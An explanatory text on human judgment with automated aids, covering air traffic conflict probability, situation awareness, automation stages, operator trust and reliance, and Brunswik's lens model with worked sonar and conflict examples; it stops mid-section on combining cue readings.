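# Human judgment in uncertain environments and the decision to rely on an automated estimate

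## Operators, displays and automated estimates

Human factors is the study of how people work with technical systems. Much of its research concerns operators, the people who monitor or control a system and judge its situation through displays. An air traffic controller watches symbols on a radar screen, a submarine sonar technician monitors processed sound, and an airport screener examines X-ray images of bags. None of them can directly observe what they are judging, and the information on the display is noisy. An automated system, or aid, often gives the operator an estimate or diagnosis of the situation, but it can also be wrong. The operator therefore has to judge both the situation and how far to rely on the aid.

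### Two aircraft on crossing paths

Suppose a controller sees two airliners at the same altitude, on paths that cross at right angles. Each flies at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. The rules require them to be at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally, or 1,000 or 2,000 feet apart vertically, depending on the altitude. A breach of these minimums is a conflict, whether or not the aircraft would collide. A controller who expects a conflict can turn one of the aircraft or change its altitude.

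The true state is whether the two aircraft will pass within 5 miles of each other. The controller cannot see it because it lies some minutes ahead. The display provides cues, which are pieces of information only imperfectly related to the true state, such as reported positions, headings, speeds and altitudes. *Determinants of Conflict Detection* proposes a model of controllers' risk judgments and tests it on 125 certified controllers in its first experiment. It identifies three distances: the distance between the crossing point and the first aircraft to reach it, the distance between the two aircraft when they are horizontally closest, and the horizontal distance between them when a growing height difference reaches 1,000 feet. The last two lie in the future, so the controller has to extrapolate them from what is on the screen.

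Errors in extrapolating an aircraft's position come mainly from the wind. Paielli and Erzberger (1996) explain in *Conflict Probability Estimation for Free Flight* that a cruising airliner usually holds a constant airspeed, so its ground speed varies with the wind, which forecasters predict imperfectly. The typical error along the flight path grows by about a quarter of a mile for every minute of prediction, while the error across the path stays near 1 mile because the aircraft's navigation corrects deviations. A position predicted twelve minutes ahead is therefore typically off by 3 miles along the path and 1 mile to the side.

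From these errors the two NASA researchers derive a probability of conflict. Their general method needs a change of coordinates, but for paths at right angles and equal speeds it reduces to a short calculation. Let *d* be the predicted minimum separation in miles and *t* the number of minutes until the aircraft reach it. The errors of the two aircraft add up to one normal distribution of passing distances, centred on *d*, with standard deviation

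σ = √(1² + (0.25*t*)²).

The probability of conflict is the part of that distribution between −5 and +5 miles (the sign shows which aircraft passes in front):

P(conflict) = Φ((5 − *d*)/σ) − Φ((−5 − *d*)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the predicted separation is 4 miles and the aircraft are 12 minutes away from it, σ is 3.16 miles and the probability is 62%. Other values follow in the same way:

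| Predicted minimum separation | 4 minutes ahead | 12 minutes ahead | 20 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 miles | almost 100% | 89% | 67% |
| 4 miles | 76% | 62% | 54% |
| 6 miles | 24% | 38% | 41% |

The specific prediction matters less the farther ahead it reaches. At 20 minutes, a predicted exact collision course and a predicted legal 6-mile pass differ by only 26 percentage points.

To check the formula, Paielli and Erzberger simulated a million randomly disturbed flights for each of 72 encounter geometries. The share that ended in conflict never differed from the calculated probability by more than 1.8 percentage points. This confirms the arithmetic for the kind of errors they assumed, which they took from an analysis of live traffic. The formula no longer holds if an aircraft makes a large turn close to the crossing point.

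Traditional controllers' displays are often cruder than this, showing only conflict or no conflict, according to Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*. Twelve minutes ahead, such a display would give the 89% and 62% pairs the same mark and leave the 38% pair unmarked. Their tool simulates each encounter many times with varying wind, speed and pilot delay, and takes the share of runs that end in conflict as the probability. It colours a pair red above 90%, orange from 40% to 90% and green below 40%, so the 62% pair would appear in orange.

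### Uncertainty in the environment and ignorance in the operator

A controller who is unsure about the 62% pair may be unsure for two different reasons. Kirlik and Strauss (2003) illustrate the difference with a coin flip in *A Systems Perspective on Situation Awareness I*. If somebody flips the coin in a locked room, a person outside can be right at most about half the time, and we can work out that limit without any psychology. If the flip is in plain view but at a distance, the observer can see the result, with an accuracy that depends on eyesight and improves by walking closer.

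Because of wind error, no amount of skill can turn a 4-mile prediction made 12 minutes ahead into a certainty. A controller who overlooks that the two aircraft are at the same altitude, however, has missed information that was on the display. Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the cues available. Paielli and Erzberger expect better wind models to slow the growth of the error, and a tool with better forecasts would give firmer probabilities for the same traffic.

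Richard Pew, in a paper in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995), edited by Garland and Endsley, judges operators by comparing what they actually know with two standards. The ideal is what experts would want the operator to know, if they could work it out at leisure or even after the event. The obtainable ideal is the part of this that well-designed displays and ordinary human abilities make available. Pew holds designers responsible for the gap between the ideal and the obtainable, and attributes the gap between the obtainable and the actual to training and individual differences. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* describes a statistical tool, the lens model, that quantifies a related distinction. It separates errors of judgment that come from the loose relation between cues and the true state from those that come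 from a person's inconsistent use of the cues.

### Situation assessment and situation awareness

Situation assessment is the process of inferring the state of a situation from the available information, and situation awareness is the knowledge that results. Mica Endsley, who gave the standard definition of situation awareness in 1988, stresses the difference in her paper in the Garland and Endsley volume. Two people can reach the same knowledge through different processes, or look at the same things in the same order and understand the situation differently.

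Endsley's definition of situation awareness has three levels. Perception is registering the relevant elements "within a volume of time and space", here two aircraft and their altitudes, headings and speeds. Comprehension is understanding what these mean together, here that the aircraft are at the same altitude and converging. Projection is forecasting what they will do next, here that they will pass about 4 miles apart in 12 minutes. Good awareness makes a good decision more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Endsley cites a study of human error in aircraft accidents in which 26.6% of cases involved a poor decision by a crew that seemed to understand its situation well enough.

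Kirlik and Strauss object that this definition, like most of the research around it, describes the awareness but neglects the situation. It mentions elements of the environment but not how well anybody could know or predict them. If one controller projects 4 minutes ahead and an equally able one projects 20, the second will be wrong more often, and the three levels don't account for that difference.

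John Flach, in the same volume as Endsley, warns that investigators first use "loss of situation awareness" to describe a pilot's failure to respond to a threat, then cite it as the cause of that failure. He compares the concept to caloric, the imaginary substance physicists once used to explain heat. Charles Billings, commenting on the conference as a whole, agrees that deficient awareness does not cause accidents, though diverted attention or a lack of time to gather data may. He also complains that researchers have done too little to describe the situations operators should be aware of.

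The three levels are still a useful list of what the controller has to do, and Kirlik and Strauss regard their approach as a complement to Endsley's because theirs cannot deal with memory or attention. But a wrong projection is not by itself evidence of a failing in the person who made it.

### Four stages of automation

Automation can take over different parts of this work. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided it into four stages, each of which can range from fully manual to fully automatic:

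- **Information acquisition.** Sensors and software collect the data: radar tracks both aircraft.
- **Information analysis.** The system combines and processes the data: the tool calculates a 62% probability of conflict.
- **Decision and action selection.** The system proposes or picks a course of action: "turn the northbound aircraft 10 degrees right".
- **Action implementation.** The system carries the action out: it sends the instruction to the aircraft.

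A system can be highly automated at one stage and manual at the next. For example, *Augmented Visual Feedback* describes information acquisition and analysis in air traffic control as highly automated, while a human controller still makes the final decision.

An experiment in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* shows how much the operator's job changes with the stage of automation. The lower degree highlighted every pair of aircraft converging at the same flight level, including near-misses, and participants had to work out which pairs would conflict. The higher degree resolved conflicts automatically by having one aircraft climb 1,000 feet. Both versions failed on the same six conflicts. Participants were still constantly judging separations when the highlighting failed, but with the automatic climbs their main part in preventing conflicts was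 to notice the six that the system had not resolved.

### Why an estimate is not a recommendation

The step from the second stage to the third is larger than it looks. "62%" describes the aircraft, but "Turn now" also depends on a judgment about how bad the possible errors are, which no amount of radar data can settle.

Paielli and Erzberger note that an early turn adds little distance but may prove unnecessary, while a late turn is more certain to be needed but is longer and harsher. Suppose, to simplify, that the controller can either turn an aircraft now or wait until it is clear whether the turn is needed, and that a late turn carries *r* times the penalty of an early one. If the probability of conflict is *p*, waiting has an expected penalty of *p* × *r*, compared with 1 for turning now, so the controller should turn now if *p* is greater than 1/*r*. At an estimated probability of 62%,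 the controller should turn now if a late turn carries twice the penalty, because the threshold is 50%, but should wait if it carries one and a half times the penalty, because the threshold is then 67%.

In practice, decisions must also account for factors such as fuel, passengers' comfort and the controller's workload. Paielli and Erzberger intend their method to advise controllers, who keep the final decision. Some displays fall between a bare probability and an instruction. For example, a display that turns orange at 40% flags pairs of aircraft for the controller to check, but someone has to choose that threshold. Nöhren and colleagues state that they assumed their thresholds and that users could adjust them.

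### Base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate

Once an aid gives an alarm or stays silent, one can count its errors. Take a simple conflict alarm and 1,000 pairs of aircraft, with invented numbers:

| | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the condition is present, here 50 of 1,000 pairs, or 5%. The hit rate is the share of real conflicts that set off the alarm, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless pairs that set it off, here 95 of 950, or 10%. The rates are easy to confuse because each has a different denominator. Despite the high hit rate and low false-alarm rate, the controller hears 95 false alarms and 45 true ones, because harmless pairs are so much more common than conflicts. An alarm that goes off more readily would have a higher hit rate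 but also a higher false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off by separating an aid's sensitivity from its criterion.

### Reliance, trust, misuse and disuse

Reliance means acting on an aid's output, as when the controller turns an aircraft because the tool shows 62%. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Trust makes reliance more likely, but other factors also affect it, such as whether the controller has time to consult the tool.

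The location of a display can also affect whether operators use an automated tool. In *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) had eight controllers work with a conflict-detection tool whose alerts were less reliable than planned because of a technical fault. The controllers used the tool only when it was on the radar controller's own display, where it improved their performance. The sample was small, but the result suggests that researchers should not infer trust directly from behaviour.

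The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on an aid more than it merits. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the automated navigation system failed. Disuse is relying on an aid less than it merits, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which are often numerous because designers ignore the base rate when they set an alarm's threshold. A controller who has heard the 95 false alarms in the table may well stop attending to the 45 true ones.

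Both terms compare how much the operator relies on the aid with how much reliance the aid merits, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether the two match. If the 62% pair would have passed 7 miles apart without intervention, the controller who turned one of the aircraft has still not misused the tool, because even if its probabilities are exactly right, 38 of every 100 such pairs pass without a conflict.

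## How far an uncertain environment limits accuracy

A controller's best yes-or-no answer about the 62% pair is "conflict", which will be right in about 62 of 100 such cases. No greater skill or different rule for using the same cues can raise that figure, so this kind of uncertainty is irreducible. If the predicted separation is still 4 miles but the aircraft are 20 minutes away from it, the best answer is right in only 54 of 100 cases. That is little better than the limit of 50 in 100 that Kirlik and Strauss give for predicting a coin flipped in a locked room.

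The limit can be higher than one half. Suppose the hidden coin is bent and lands heads 70% of the time. Somebody who always calls heads is right 70% of the time, and nobody can do better. A person who tries to anticipate the tails, calling heads on 70% of flips and tails on the other 30%, is right on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. Variation in a person's answers that is unrelated to how the coin lands only adds errors, and the same is true of judgments of distance or risk.

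### Ideal and obtainable awareness

Kirlik and Strauss use the coin in the locked room to illustrate Pew's distinction between ideal awareness and the part of it that an operator can obtain. In their reading, both fall to one half. But Pew lets experts define the ideal after the event, when they can unlock the door and see how the coin landed. Billings reads Pew this way in the volume edited by Garland and Endsley, and calls the ideal unattainable because nobody has the benefit of hindsight before the event.

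If the ideal includes hindsight, no display can fully close the gap that Pew assigns to designers, so designers are not responsible for all of it. According to Billings, the gap may arise because the situation is too indeterminate to describe, as in some natural disasters, or because engineers do not understand the system well enough to model it. More often, he thinks, the information exists but never reaches the operator, because the designer did not foresee the need for it or wanted to keep the operator from interfering.

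Pew thinks it is unfair to judge crew members by a goal they cannot reach in practice. His obtainable ideal is therefore a lower standard than the best possible rule, which may require arithmetic that no controller can do mentally. Pew does not quantify either standard. Researchers can use the lens model to estimate how accurate the best rule would be and then divide an operator's remaining shortfall into parts.

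### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model in the 1950s. In its diagram, lines spread out from the true state to the cues and converge on the person's judgment, like light passing through a lens. Each cue has an ecological validity, which is its correlation with the true state, and a utilization, which is its correlation with the judgment. Achievement is the correlation between judgments and true states over many cases.

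Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe a study by Hillel Einhorn of patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Physicians looked at biopsy slides and estimated how long each patient would survive. The cues were features of the slides, and the true state was the number of months the patient lived. A sonar technician does a task of the same form when estimating a vessel's range from several features of the processed sound.

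Researchers usually fit two linear regressions to the same cues, *X*₁ to *X*ₖ:

*O* = *b*₁*X*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*X*ₖ + *e*(O)

*Y* = *w*₁*X*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*X*ₖ + *e*(Y)

Here *O* is the true state and *Y* the judgment. The *b*'s are the weights that best predict the true state, the *w*'s are the weights that best reproduce the person's judgments, and each *e* is the part that the cues leave unexplained, called the residual. Two papers from 1964, one by Hursch, Hammond and Hursch and the other by Tucker, showed how achievement, *r*, depends on these regressions. Their result is the lens model equation:

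*r* = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

- Re is environmental predictability, the correlation between the true states and the best linear predictions of them.
- Rs is consistency, the correlation between the person's judgments and the predictions of that person's own regression. Somebody who gives different answers to identical displays has an Rs below 1.
- G is knowledge, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It equals 1 if the person's weights are proportional to the best ones.
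- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. A positive C suggests that the person is using something valid that the regressions miss, such as an unlisted cue or a nonlinear relation.

The equation holds because residuals from a least-squares regression do not correlate with any weighted sum of the same cues. When *O* and *Y* are scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the true state is the sum of a predictable part with standard deviation Re and a residual with standard deviation √(1 − Re²). The judgment divides in the same way, with Rs in place of Re. When we multiply judgment by true state and average over cases, the cross-terms average to zero. The two predictable parts give G·Re·Rs, and the two residuals give the term with C.

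If C is zero, achievement cannot exceed Re, because neither G nor Rs can be greater than 1. For the coin in the locked room, Re is 0, so everyone's expected achievement is also 0, which for a fair coin means being right half the time.

### What better sensors and better consistency would add

Suppose that a sonar technician estimates the ranges of contacts from a display. The display's cues predict the true ranges with a correlation (Re) of 0.80. The technician's knowledge of how to weight the cues (G) is 0.90, the consistency of the technician's judgments (Rs) is 0.85, and the knowledge not captured by the linear models (C) is 0. The technician's achievement, which is the correlation between the estimated and true ranges, is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.61. A judge who weighted the same cues perfectly and consistently would reach only 0.80.

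The table shows the effects of different improvements. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the errors left after the best linear rescaling of the estimates, which is 10 × √(1 − *r*²). Someone who ignored the display and always answered "65 miles" would have errors with a standard deviation of 10 miles.

| Change | Achievement | Remaining error (miles) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 7.9 |
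| Better sensors: Re rises to 0.90 | 0.69 | 7.3 |
| Better consistency: Rs rises to 0.95 | 0.68 | 7.3 |
| Better knowledge: G rises to 1.00 | 0.68 | 7.3 |
| Perfect information, same technician | 0.77 | 6.4 |
| Perfect technician, same information | 0.80 | 6.0 |

Raising any one of the three factors by 0.10 helps about equally, though raising the smallest helps slightly more. In this example, perfecting the technician would help a little more than perfecting the information, but even a perfect technician would typically be off by 6 miles. An accident investigator would therefore have no grounds for calling a 6-mile error a lapse.

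Because the factors multiply, the value of a better sensor also depends on who uses it. Raising Re by 0.10 adds 0.08 to this technician's achievement, but would add only 0.05 for a colleague whose knowledge and consistency multiply to 0.50.

The limit of 0.80 applies to linear use of the listed cues. Suppose the technician also hears something in the sound that the researchers left out, and C is 0.30. This adds 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.53, or 0.09, and brings achievement to 0.71. A person can do better than Re if Re is low and C is high. Re is therefore an estimate of the environment's limit, and its accuracy depends on the researchers' list of cues and choice of rule.

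### Why judgments should vary less than reality

Judgments can correlate perfectly with the true values and still have the wrong average or the wrong spread, and both errors matter in practice. Kirlik and Strauss plot judged distances against true distances in four graphs, each with a correlation of exactly 1. In two of the graphs, the average judgments for the same situation are 11 and 80 miles. In the other two, the standard deviations of the judgments are 5.9 and 17.7 miles.

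In 1988 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a measure that includes these errors. It starts from the mean squared error, MSE, which is the average of (*Y* − *O*)² over all cases. Murphy compared this with the MSE of somebody who gives the same answer every time, namely the average of the true states. The MSE of that constant answer is the variance of the true states, sO². The skill score is

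SS = 1 − MSE/sO².

It is 1 for perfect judgments, 0 for judgments no better than the constant answer, and negative for judgments that are worse. If Ȳ and Ō are the average judgment and the average true state, and sY and sO their standard deviations, the MSE is equal to (Ȳ − Ō)² + sY² + sO² − 2*r*·sY·sO. Dividing by sO² and rearranging gives Murphy's decomposition:

SS = *r*² − (*r* − sY/sO)² − ((Ȳ − Ō)/sO)²

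The term *r*² is the skill the judgments could have, given their correlation with the truth. The second term, regression bias, is a deduction for judgments that are too spread out or too close together. The third, base-rate bias, is a deduction for judgments that are too high or too low on average.

Regression bias is zero only when sY = *r*·sO. In an uncertain environment *r* is below 1, so the best judgments vary less than the true values. With an achievement of 0.61 and true ranges that have a standard deviation of 10 miles, the technician's estimates should have a standard deviation of 6.1 miles. If their average is also right, the skill score is 0.37. If the estimates vary as much as the true ranges, the score falls to 0.22.

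Suppose the technician's estimates vary as much as the true ranges, and one of them is 75 miles, 10 above the average. Part of that 10 miles reflects the vessel's real position and part is noise. Across many contacts given the same estimate, the true range averages about 71 miles, so 71 would have been the better estimate.

When judgments have the right average and the same spread as reality, the skill score reduces to 2*r* − 1. An operator whose achievement, *r*, is below one half would then do better to ignore the display and always report the average. If the judgments are spread too widely, the score can be negative even when the correlation is perfect. Kirlik and Strauss imagine a sonar technician who places vessels between 20 and 100 miles away when they are actually between 50 and 80. If the standard deviations are in the same proportion as these ranges, the judgments' standard deviation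 is 2.67 times that of the actual distances (sY/sO = 2.67), and a technician with a correlation of 1 and the right average would have a skill score of −1.8.

Moderate estimates are best only if squared error is the right penalty. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, point out that the lens model equation implicitly weights overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, which may not suit real work. A technician with properly moderate estimates will seldom report a vessel as close as 50 miles, and missing a close one may be far worse than a false alarm. The crew can allow for this when deciding what to do, without distorting the estimate.

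### The expanded lens model

A low Re may be due to the sea, the sensors or the display. A low Rs may mean that the technician misreads the display or combines correct readings erratically. Stewart and Lusk split both terms in 1994 to separate these possibilities. Kirlik and Strauss adopted the resulting expanded lens model for operators who work through displays.

The model follows information through a chain. Sensors extract data from the situation, and software turns the data into the cues on the display. The operator registers those cues, perhaps imperfectly, and turns what he or she has registered into a judgment. The skill score then has seven components. The model omits C because it is usually small:

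SS = (RO.T × VT.X × G × VU.X × RY.U)² − regression bias − base-rate bias

The table gives invented values for the sonar technician.

| Component | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental predictability, RO.T | How well the sensor data predict the true range | 0.90 |
| Fidelity of the information system, VT.X | How much of that predictability remains in the displayed cues | 0.89 |
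| Knowledge, G | How well the technician's weighting matches the best one | 0.90 |
| Consistency of information acquisition, VU.X | How reliably the technician registers the displayed cues | 0.94 |
| Consistency of information processing, RY.U | How reliably the technician turns registered cues into an estimate | 0.90 |
| Regression bias | Estimates vary 0.9 times as much as the true ranges | 0.08 |
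| Base-rate bias | Estimates are 2 miles too high on average | 0.04 |

The two components marked V are ratios. VT.X is the correlation between the true state and its best prediction from the displayed cues, divided by the same correlation for the sensor data. If the display loses no information, the ratio is 1, even if the sea is noisy and RO.T is well below 1. VU.X is the corresponding ratio for the technician.

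The first five values multiply to 0.61, as before, and the skill score is 0.37 − 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.25. A display that lost no information would raise the score to 0.38. Removing the two biases would raise it to 0.37 without new equipment. The technician would only have to subtract 2 miles from each estimate and move it towards the average.

Kirlik and Strauss relate these components to the frameworks of Parasuraman and Endsley. Additional sensors belong to Parasuraman's first stage of automation and should improve RO.T. Software that combines or filters data belongs to the second stage and should improve VT.X. For the operator, registering cues corresponds to Endsley's perception, knowledge corresponds to comprehension, and judging the future corresponds to projection. Endsley's definition includes nothing that corresponds to the sensors and the display.

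Strauss and Kirlik reported the first empirical test of the approach in a companion paper, also from 2003. They used it to separate the effects of display design from those of individual differences. Karelaia and Hogarth later included the experiment in their meta-analysis.

### Five decades of lens model studies

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model statistics from 78 works dated 1954 to 2006, covering 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments. The tasks range from hail forecasting and the diagnosis of pneumonia to collision detection with automated alerts. Most were simpler than an operator's tasks. 208 of the environments came from laboratory experiments, and 159 had only two or three cues. *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), the version published in *Psychological Bulletin*, covers a slightly different set of 249 environments from 86 papers and reaches the same main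 conclusions.

Kaufmann and colleagues analysed a smaller set of 31 studies. They excluded any study in which people received feedback or had an opportunity to learn, on the grounds that managers and physicians seldom find out how accurate their judgments were. They also argued that earlier averages were too low because they ignored measurement error. Errors in measuring two quantities weaken the correlation between them:

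observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

For instance, if both measures have a reliability of 0.73, an observed correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.55. The table gives the averages from both analyses. Those in the "uncorrected" column are already adjusted for differences in sample size.

| | Karelaia and Hogarth, all environments | Karelaia and Hogarth, no learning | Kaufmann and colleagues, uncorrected | Kaufmann and colleagues, corrected |
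|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, *r* | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge, G | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Environmental predictability, Re | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Consistency, Rs | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The difference between the headline figures of 0.55 and 0.39 comes mainly from learning. For tasks without learning, Karelaia and Hogarth's averages are close to Kaufmann and colleagues' uncorrected averages. In those tasks, people's achievement is 0.44, well below the 0.72 that the best linear rule would reach. C averages only 0.05 over all the environments.

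The corrected figure of 0.45 is too high as a description of performance on the job. Correcting for poor measurement of the true state makes sense, because poor measurement makes the environment look less predictable than it is. But Kaufmann and colleagues also corrected for the judges' own unreliability, using figures for how closely people's repeated judgments of the same cases agree. This unreliability is inconsistency, which the lens model is supposed to measure, and it remains in the judgments an organisation gets when it relies on a technician.

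In the corrected results, achievement also varied by field, from 0.24 in psychology to 0.55 in business. Experts (0.47) and students (0.46) hardly differed. Karelaia and Hogarth likewise found no effect of initial expertise on achievement. After allowing for differences between the tasks, they found that experts applied their own weighting more consistently than novices did, but that the weighting itself was no better.

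### Performance in noisy and predictable environments

Karelaia and Hogarth conclude that people can perform about equally well in noisy and predictable environments. They measure performance as G·Rs, the product of knowledge (G) and consistency (Rs), which is the operator's share of achievement. This product averaged 0.66, and its correlation with environmental predictability was only 0.06. Neither knowledge nor consistency was noticeably better in the more predictable environments.

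People's accuracy could still differ between environments. Leaving out C, an average performance of 0.66 gives an achievement of 0.59 where Re is 0.90 and 0.33 where Re is 0.50. A manager who compared only results would see a large difference between two equally skilled crews working in these environments. To compare the crews fairly, the manager would have to divide each crew's achievement by the predictability of its environment (Re).

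The finding of equal performance rests mostly on laboratory tasks, and the 48 field studies are an important exception to it. In the 45 field studies that allowed the comparison, environmental predictability correlated 0.52 with consistency and 0.35 with performance. Noise in the field thus seems to reduce accuracy in two ways, because the cues are less informative and people also use them less consistently. The studies differed in many other ways, however, so noise may not be the cause. Still, every field study had more than three cues, compared with only a quarter of the laboratory studies, and in this respect the field studies are closer to an operator's work.

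Noise also makes it hard to learn from experience. Karelaia and Hogarth examined 163 environments with results from before and after practice, which averaged about 100 trials. Mean achievement rose by 0.18, from 0.41. Information about the task, such as how strongly each cue is related to the true state, contributed to the improvement, but they found no evidence that telling people the correct answer after each judgment did. The sonar example suggests why. Even a technician with perfect weights and consistency would often be wrong by 6 miles, so a 6-mile error is weak evidence about whether the weights need changing.

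### Replacing judges with models of themselves

Inconsistency is the only human shortfall that a computer can remove without new knowledge of the environment. In a method called bootstrapping, a researcher fits a regression to the operator's past judgments and uses it to make the next ones. The regression keeps the operator's weights, good or bad, but applies them consistently, so its expected achievement is G·Re. For the sonar technician, this is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72, compared with the technician's own 0.61.

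In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, linear models of the judges would have averaged 0.64, while the judges themselves averaged 0.55. The models' advantage was larger when the environment was predictable and the judge inconsistent. It was smaller when C was large, because a linear model of the judge leaves out whatever the judge knows beyond the listed cues. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that a proper test requires new cases that were not used to fit the model.

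Kaufmann and colleagues put the models' advantage over people at 0.07 before corrections and 0.23 after. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, a follow-up from 2016, repeats both figures. But the 0.23 compares a corrected value for the models (0.62) with an uncorrected value for the people (0.39). If both are corrected, the people's value rises to 0.45 and the advantage is 0.17. The 0.23 therefore exaggerates the gain from consistency alone, though that gain is still substantial.

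### Objections to the approach

The most technical objection is that linear regression can miss a nonlinear relationship. In the conflict example, the sign of the passing distance shows which aircraft passes in front. Pairs at −8 and +8 miles are both safe, and pairs near 0 are in conflict. If positive and negative distances are equally common, the linear correlation between signed distance and conflict is zero, even though the distance fully determines whether there is a conflict. A researcher who used this cue in a linear regression would wrongly conclude that conflicts were unpredictable. Dropping the sign would largely solve the problem, provided the researcher thought to do it.

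For the same reason, a display can seem to add information that the sensors did not collect. If software calculates the passing distance from positions and headings, it may give a linear regression a much better cue than the raw data, and VT.X can then exceed 1. Researchers can also describe the operator's strategy with rules instead of regression, as in a version by Rothrock and Kirlik that Kirlik and Strauss mention.

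Fixed weights can also misrepresent what people do. Brunswik expected people to switch between overlapping cues depending on which are available. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that a regression using the same weights for every case cannot capture this, so sensible switching may look like inconsistency. Overlapping cues also make G, the measure of knowledge, harder to interpret. Suppose two cues correlate at 0.90, the best rule gives weight to only one, and the operator uses only the other. G is still 0.90, because it compares the two sets of predictions, not the weights.

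The method also needs a lot of data, because a small study can make an unpredictable environment look fairly predictable. Researchers must express the true state, the cues and the judgments as numbers and record many cases for each operator. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, a quarter of the environments had no more than about 25 judgments per person. With 25 cases and five cues unrelated to the true state, a regression will still explain 5/24 of the variance on average, a multiple correlation of about 0.45.

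Kirlik and Strauss admit that such data may be impossible to collect in field studies, and they do not recommend the method for every purpose. They add that anyone who draws conclusions about an operator's thinking from a handful of cases faces the same problem. They are referring to researchers in naturalistic decision making, which is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings. Some of these researchers consider informal models essential to their work. Kirlik and Strauss see value in observing people at work but want models formal enough for others to test. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust precise estimates from small studies, but informal conclusions drawn from the same data are no safer.

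The model leaves out memory, attention, communication and emotion, as Kirlik and Strauss concede. A low VU.X would indicate that a technician's problem lies in reading the display, but not whether the technician looked away, misread a number or forgot it. These problems have different remedies, so a designer would still need other methods, such as tracking eye movements or questioning the technician during a pause.

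The averages also have a limitation, because researchers often choose how predictable a laboratory environment will be. The mean Re of 0.79 therefore partly reflects what experimenters find convenient, and it does not show how predictable air traffic or the sea is. Karelaia and Hogarth say that the 259 environments are not a representative sample. Finding the limit for a particular job requires measuring it there, as Paielli and Erzberger did for conflicts by analyzing live traffic.

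### Correspondence and coherence

All the measures so far compare judgments with the world. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond called this standard correspondence and contrasted it with coherence. Dunwoody (2009) explains in *Introduction to the special issue* that correspondence criteria test how accurately people judge or predict events, while coherence criteria test judgments against logic or another formal model.

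A judgment can meet the standard of coherence but fail that of correspondence, or the reverse. A controller who gives the 62% pair a 90% chance of conflict and a 10% chance of passing safely is coherent, because the two numbers add up to 100%, but inaccurate. A controller who gives the pair a 62% chance of conflict and a 45% chance of passing safely has the first number right but is incoherent. An operator can check coherence at once, but to check correspondence, somebody has to find out what actually happened, usually over many cases.

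Mosier (2009) argues in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* that cockpit automation has made this kind of checking more important. Early pilots judged height and distance from what they could see and feel, and they avoided clouds and darkness because their senses were unreliable there. Modern pilots read their position from instruments that are far more precise than any view from the window. Mosier argues that their main task is to make sure that settings, flight modes and displays agree with each other (coherence). If they do, the pilot can normally trust the instruments to be accurate as well (correspondence).

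Mosier's main example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. Investigators believe the pilots intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode in which their setting of "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 880 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending nearly four times as fast as intended. It hit a mountain several miles short of the airport. The environment did not make this error unavoidable, because a check for coherence could have revealed that the mode and the setting were inconsistent with the planned approach.

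Mosier's argument is convincing for quantities that instruments measure directly, such as altitude and position, but weaker for predictions. A controller's displays may agree about where two aircraft are now, but if their predicted separation 12 minutes ahead is 4 miles, there is still a 38% chance that no conflict will occur. The same is true of sonar, where the sea adds noise to the signal before any instrument receives it. In such cases, consistent displays rule out some mistakes, but the irreducible uncertainty remains.

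Not everyone finds Hammond's distinction between coherence and correspondence helpful. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, argues that researchers came to see the original notions as too narrow and changed their meaning considerably. People whose judgments are coherent also tend to be accurate. *How generalizable is good judgment?* reports that "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events, equalled or outperformed less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of coherence. This is evidence about people, however, and a particular estimate can still be perfectly coherent and wrong.

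## Limits on combining information

In the lens model, an operator falls short of the environment's limit because of imperfect knowledge or imperfect consistency. Both depend on mental work that people can do only a little of at a time. Suppose a technician has to combine four readings, each on a scale from 1 to 9, into one rating of how threatening a contact is. The readings are 7, 4, 6 and 3, and the best weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct rating is

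0.4 × 7 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.5.

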